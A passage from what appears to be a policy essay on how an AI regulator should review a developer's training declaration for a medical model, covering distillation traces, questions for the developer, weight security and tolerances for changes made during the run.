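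The effect could also be small. This model is smaller than the s1 student and might have less reasoning ability to activate. If the traces deal only with diagnosis, they may do little for other skills. The reviewer can't tell from the form, but could ask for checkpoints from just before and just after training on the traces and compare their scores.

The traces are also the only source whose subject matter one person could check in full. At 100 words each, the 5,000 questions would take about 33 hours to read. Reading the answers too would take about 2,500 hours, so one person could check only a sample of them.

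### The questions that go back

The EU's AI Office sent its own first letters of this kind on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The reviewer's letter should ask for things that inspectors can check:

1. What will the finished model do with code, and how does a pilot model trained without it score on the clinical tests?
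2. What are the 5,000 questions that Corvid-3 answered, and how many of them are medical?
3. What does the developer know about Corvid-3's training compute, and about any models that Corvid-3 learned from?
4. Could the developer use fewer hospital notes, and what agreement does it have with each hospital?
5. Which documents did it use to measure the filter's recall, and why did the filter not cover the traces?
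6. What will the 240 chips do when they are not training this model?

Suppose the developer replies that 3,000 of the 5,000 questions are mathematics and programming problems because practice in reasoning carries over to diagnosis. This is a plausible argument that the model would be useful, but it weakens the case for a medical exemption. The reviewer could approve the pre-training and withhold approval of the traces until the authority has tested a checkpoint. If the full set of traces then raised the programming score sharply but barely improved the clinical score, the developer would have to drop the 3,000 questions.

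That condition works only if the weights stay in the monitored facility. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips outside such facilities, which is enough to run the held-back stage in six minutes. Someone who took a copy of the weights could run that stage without the authority noticing.

### When the plan changes during the run

The EU requires providers to update their summaries every six months, or sooner if new training data makes a material difference, but this run would be over in four weeks. OpenAI declared that its data disclosures for GPT-6 Astra also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". A declaration that broad would be unacceptable for an exemption tied to particular data.

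Scher and colleagues offer a better starting point, in which the authority approves a set of small changes in advance and the developer reports them when it makes them. Article IV has no procedure for larger changes, so the authority could require an amended declaration for them. It could also let the shares of the main sources drift by half a percentage point. Honest developers can stay within that limit, as the MoganBert team did.

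*A change of teacher* should always require an amendment. Half a percentage point of this run is 12.5 billion tokens, 250 times the entire set of traces, so a change of teacher would never exceed a tolerance based on shares. Suppose Corvid-3's maker releases a much stronger version in the second week, and the developer regenerates its traces. The parameters, tokens, FLOP and subject mix would stay the same. Only the version number would change, but the reviewer's judgement of the traces would no longer apply.

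*A change in the remaining pre-training text* should require one if it exceeds the tolerance. Suppose a checkpoint in the fourth week is bad at calculating doses, and the developer wants to raise code from 10% to 30% of the last 300 billion tokens. Code's share of the whole run would rise only to 12.4%, but the developer would in effect have added a new stage, which needs its own line and explanation. The new data would not match the fingerprint, so inspectors who compared the two would notice an undeclared change.

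The developer should file the amendment, with a new fingerprint, before making the change, and could continue training on the approved data while it waits. Each amendment should include the earlier versions, much as the EU's template links to previous summaries. The authority should measure the total change from the version it first approved. Otherwise a developer could raise the share of code from 10% to 15% in ten steps of half a percentage point without needing approval.
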